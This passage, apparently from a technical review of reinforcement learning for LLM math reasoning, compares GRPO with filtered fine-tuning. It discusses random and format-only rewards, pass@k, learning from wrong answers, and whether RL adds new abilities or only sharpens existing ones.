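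Training on thousands of its own correct answers therefore did not change the model's accuracy when it always chose the most probable token. This counts against exposure bias as the main obstacle, but the filtered data also contained few answers to hard questions, because the base model rarely solves them. In a broader set of 100 questions, a third of them hard, only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept were to hard questions. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard questions, so limiting the number of answers kept per question might have narrowed the gap between GRPO and filtered fine-tuning.

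The three-round version, in which the model wrote new answers between rounds, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Fresh samples could be worth more than this, because GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. The 3.2 points are also uncertain, because the three-round version trained for more steps and rerunning the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Even if fresh samples do help, the benefit may not come from their prefixes. A better model solves harder questions, so its later samples include right answers that the base model seldom produced.

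GRPO also used a learning rate five times higher, compared answers within each group and, most importantly, learned from wrong answers.

### Random and format-only rewards

Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with each of two rewards that ignored correctness, using the broader set of questions. A random reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%. A reward for stating a final answer in the right form gave 63.7%, while the usual reward gave 78.7% in the matching run. All three models trained on text they had generated themselves at that stage of training, so the source of the prefixes can't explain these differences.

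A random reward, like the constant reward that had sharpened a translation model, favours no answer and adds only noise, but here the noise did harm. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) cites earlier work in which rewards unrelated to correctness amplified behaviour learned in pretraining. Whether this amplification helps presumably depends on how good that behaviour was.

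The format-only reward did much better when the model sampled its answers. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, about half the gain from the correctness reward on the same questions. On GSM8K's school math problems, the format-only reward did as well as the correctness reward, raising accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%, compared with 92.7% for correctness. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise finds that short reinforcement learning mainly teaches formatting. Some apparent gains in reasoning may therefore come from learning to finish with a readable answer.

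### Repeated attempts and sharpening

Researchers often test for sharpening with pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they sample n answers to each question, count the c right ones, and average

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the questions. A question that the model gets right one time in twenty contributes 5% to pass@1 but 96% to pass@64. Training that only makes occasional successes reliable will therefore raise pass@1 and leave pass@64 almost unchanged.

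In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 questions within 64 attempts, compared with 95.7% to 96.7% for the GRPO models. GRPO had made the model more reliable without widening the range of questions it could solve, which is the result sharpening would produce. However, the base model had failed on only two questions, so there were almost none left on which the GRPO models could show new abilities. Some of the base model's successes may also have been lucky guesses, since every answer is a single whole number.

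*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested sharpening directly by sampling the base model's answers in proportion to the fourth power of each whole answer's probability, which favours the more probable answers. On the competition problems in MATH-500, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On the harder AIME problems it brought no consistent gain. The sampling method is approximate and produced more repetition in long answers, so a better sampler might improve accuracy further.

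They then let the base model write each answer but replaced its token with the GRPO model's wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. Only about 4% of the tokens changed, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. The model has written nothing before the first word, so a better first word has nothing to do with exposure bias, although it may lead the model to check its later work.

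The later substitutions contributed more, and some may well have prevented or repaired mistakes. In one example, the base model had counted the solutions shared by two sets twice, and the substituted version checked for this overlap. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not give the same benefit.

### How much fresh samples matter

Zhao and colleagues consider fresh samples far more important than Chaudhry's experiment suggests. They started with models that already reasoned at length, sampled new answers at every step, and kept only correct ones of up to 3,500 tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. When they refreshed a larger model's samples only seven times over the equivalent of 350 steps, its answers became only slightly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.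 They concluded that on-policy data was the main reason their method worked.

Both versions trained on the model's own text and differed only in how recent that text was. Repeated selection may explain part of the result, because each new batch comes from a model that already writes shorter answers, so 350 rounds of selecting short answers can shorten them more than seven rounds can. Repeated selection doesn't explain the lost accuracy, but the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark. The training also aimed to favour the shorter of the solutions the model could already produce, and wrong answers may add little to that task.

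*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether fresh samples can improve accuracy. It drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems and resampled throughout training. On three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6% before training, 56.1% after filtered fine-tuning and 56.3% after GRPO. The filtered method corrected for samples that had become slightly out of date, and it reached 52.3% without that correction. A smaller Llama model scored 27.6% after filtered fine-tuning and 28.4% after GRPO.

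Frequent resampling can therefore remove nearly all of GRPO's advantage, which suggests that three rounds were too few in Chaudhry's experiment. The much larger supply of questions may also have helped narrow the gap. Even with frequent resampling, filtered fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first, then slowed as the model's entropy collapsed, and GRPO overtook it.

### Learning from wrong answers

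Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the reward separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its right answers more probable, and another only to make its wrong answers less probable. The scores are percentages.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
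|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Learning only from wrong answers did almost as well as GRPO on a single attempt and kept the variety that learning only from right answers lost. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are only one to three problems out of 30, so the MATH results are more convincing. Every copy of the model trained on its own text, and the large differences in variety came from how training used the reward.

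The gradient helps explain them. Suppose the model writes "Sydney" in the earlier example, where "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Under the loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse, one large step lowers the score of "Sydney" by 0.21 and raises the scores of "Canberra" and "Melbourne" by 0.18 and 0.03, in proportion to their probabilities. The probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.67. The penalty doesn't identify the right answer, so it helps only if the model already ranks that answer highly among the alternatives.

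*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows another way wrong answers can help. A small transformer learned to rewrite strings of symbols by known rules. The harder problems took too many steps for the output limit, so the model had to find shortcuts that combined several steps. Some of the shortcuts it tried were invalid but still led to the right final answer.

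Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right, and a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the GRPO weights gives a net push on the shortcut proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose four of eight answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one right answer and three wrong ones. The shortcut's rate among right answers minus its rate among wrong answers is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Filtered fine-tuning makes it more likely because it trains only on the right answers, including the one that contains the shortcut.

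Abdulsalam and colleagues found this pattern in training. With filtered fine-tuning on its own samples, the model improved quickly, then levelled off and used many invalid shortcuts. With GRPO, it kept improving and used mostly valid shortcuts. Both methods trained on the model's own output, so GRPO's use of wrong answers is a much better explanation for the gap than the source of the prefixes.

Wrong answers aren't always useful. Xiong and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE did better after they removed questions where every answer was wrong, which GRPO ignores automatically. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether each update moved a model towards the answers it would give at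 the end of training. In GRPO, updates from right answers did, but updates from wrong answers mostly moved it away. They suggest that this keeps the model exploring, which would fit the preserved variety. The measurement doesn't show that the exploration finds better answers.

### Selecting old abilities or adding new ones

Much of the recent evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model can already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that reinforcement learning fixed 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had originally got wrong, and that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's abilities, partly because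 pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that models can learn to solve hard problems while forgetting easy ones, so overall pass@k can stay flat or fall even though the models have gained some new abilities.

Before reinforcement learning, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways. Each strategy suited half of the problems. On harder puzzles, models that knew only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while those that knew both learned to choose between them and reached at least 95%. No model developed a new strategy. The models choose a strategy near the start of a solution, before errors have had much chance to compound.

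Abdulsalam and colleagues offer the clearest evidence for new abilities. On the two hardest levels of their rewriting task, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the GRPO model reliably solved problems within 16. GRPO also taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits in ways that its starting version rarely managed in 1,024 attempts. These solutions were new combinations of simpler steps that the models already knew.

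Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the result depends on the model's state before training, in particular whether it knows the individual steps and ever samples a complete solution. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions performed every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.
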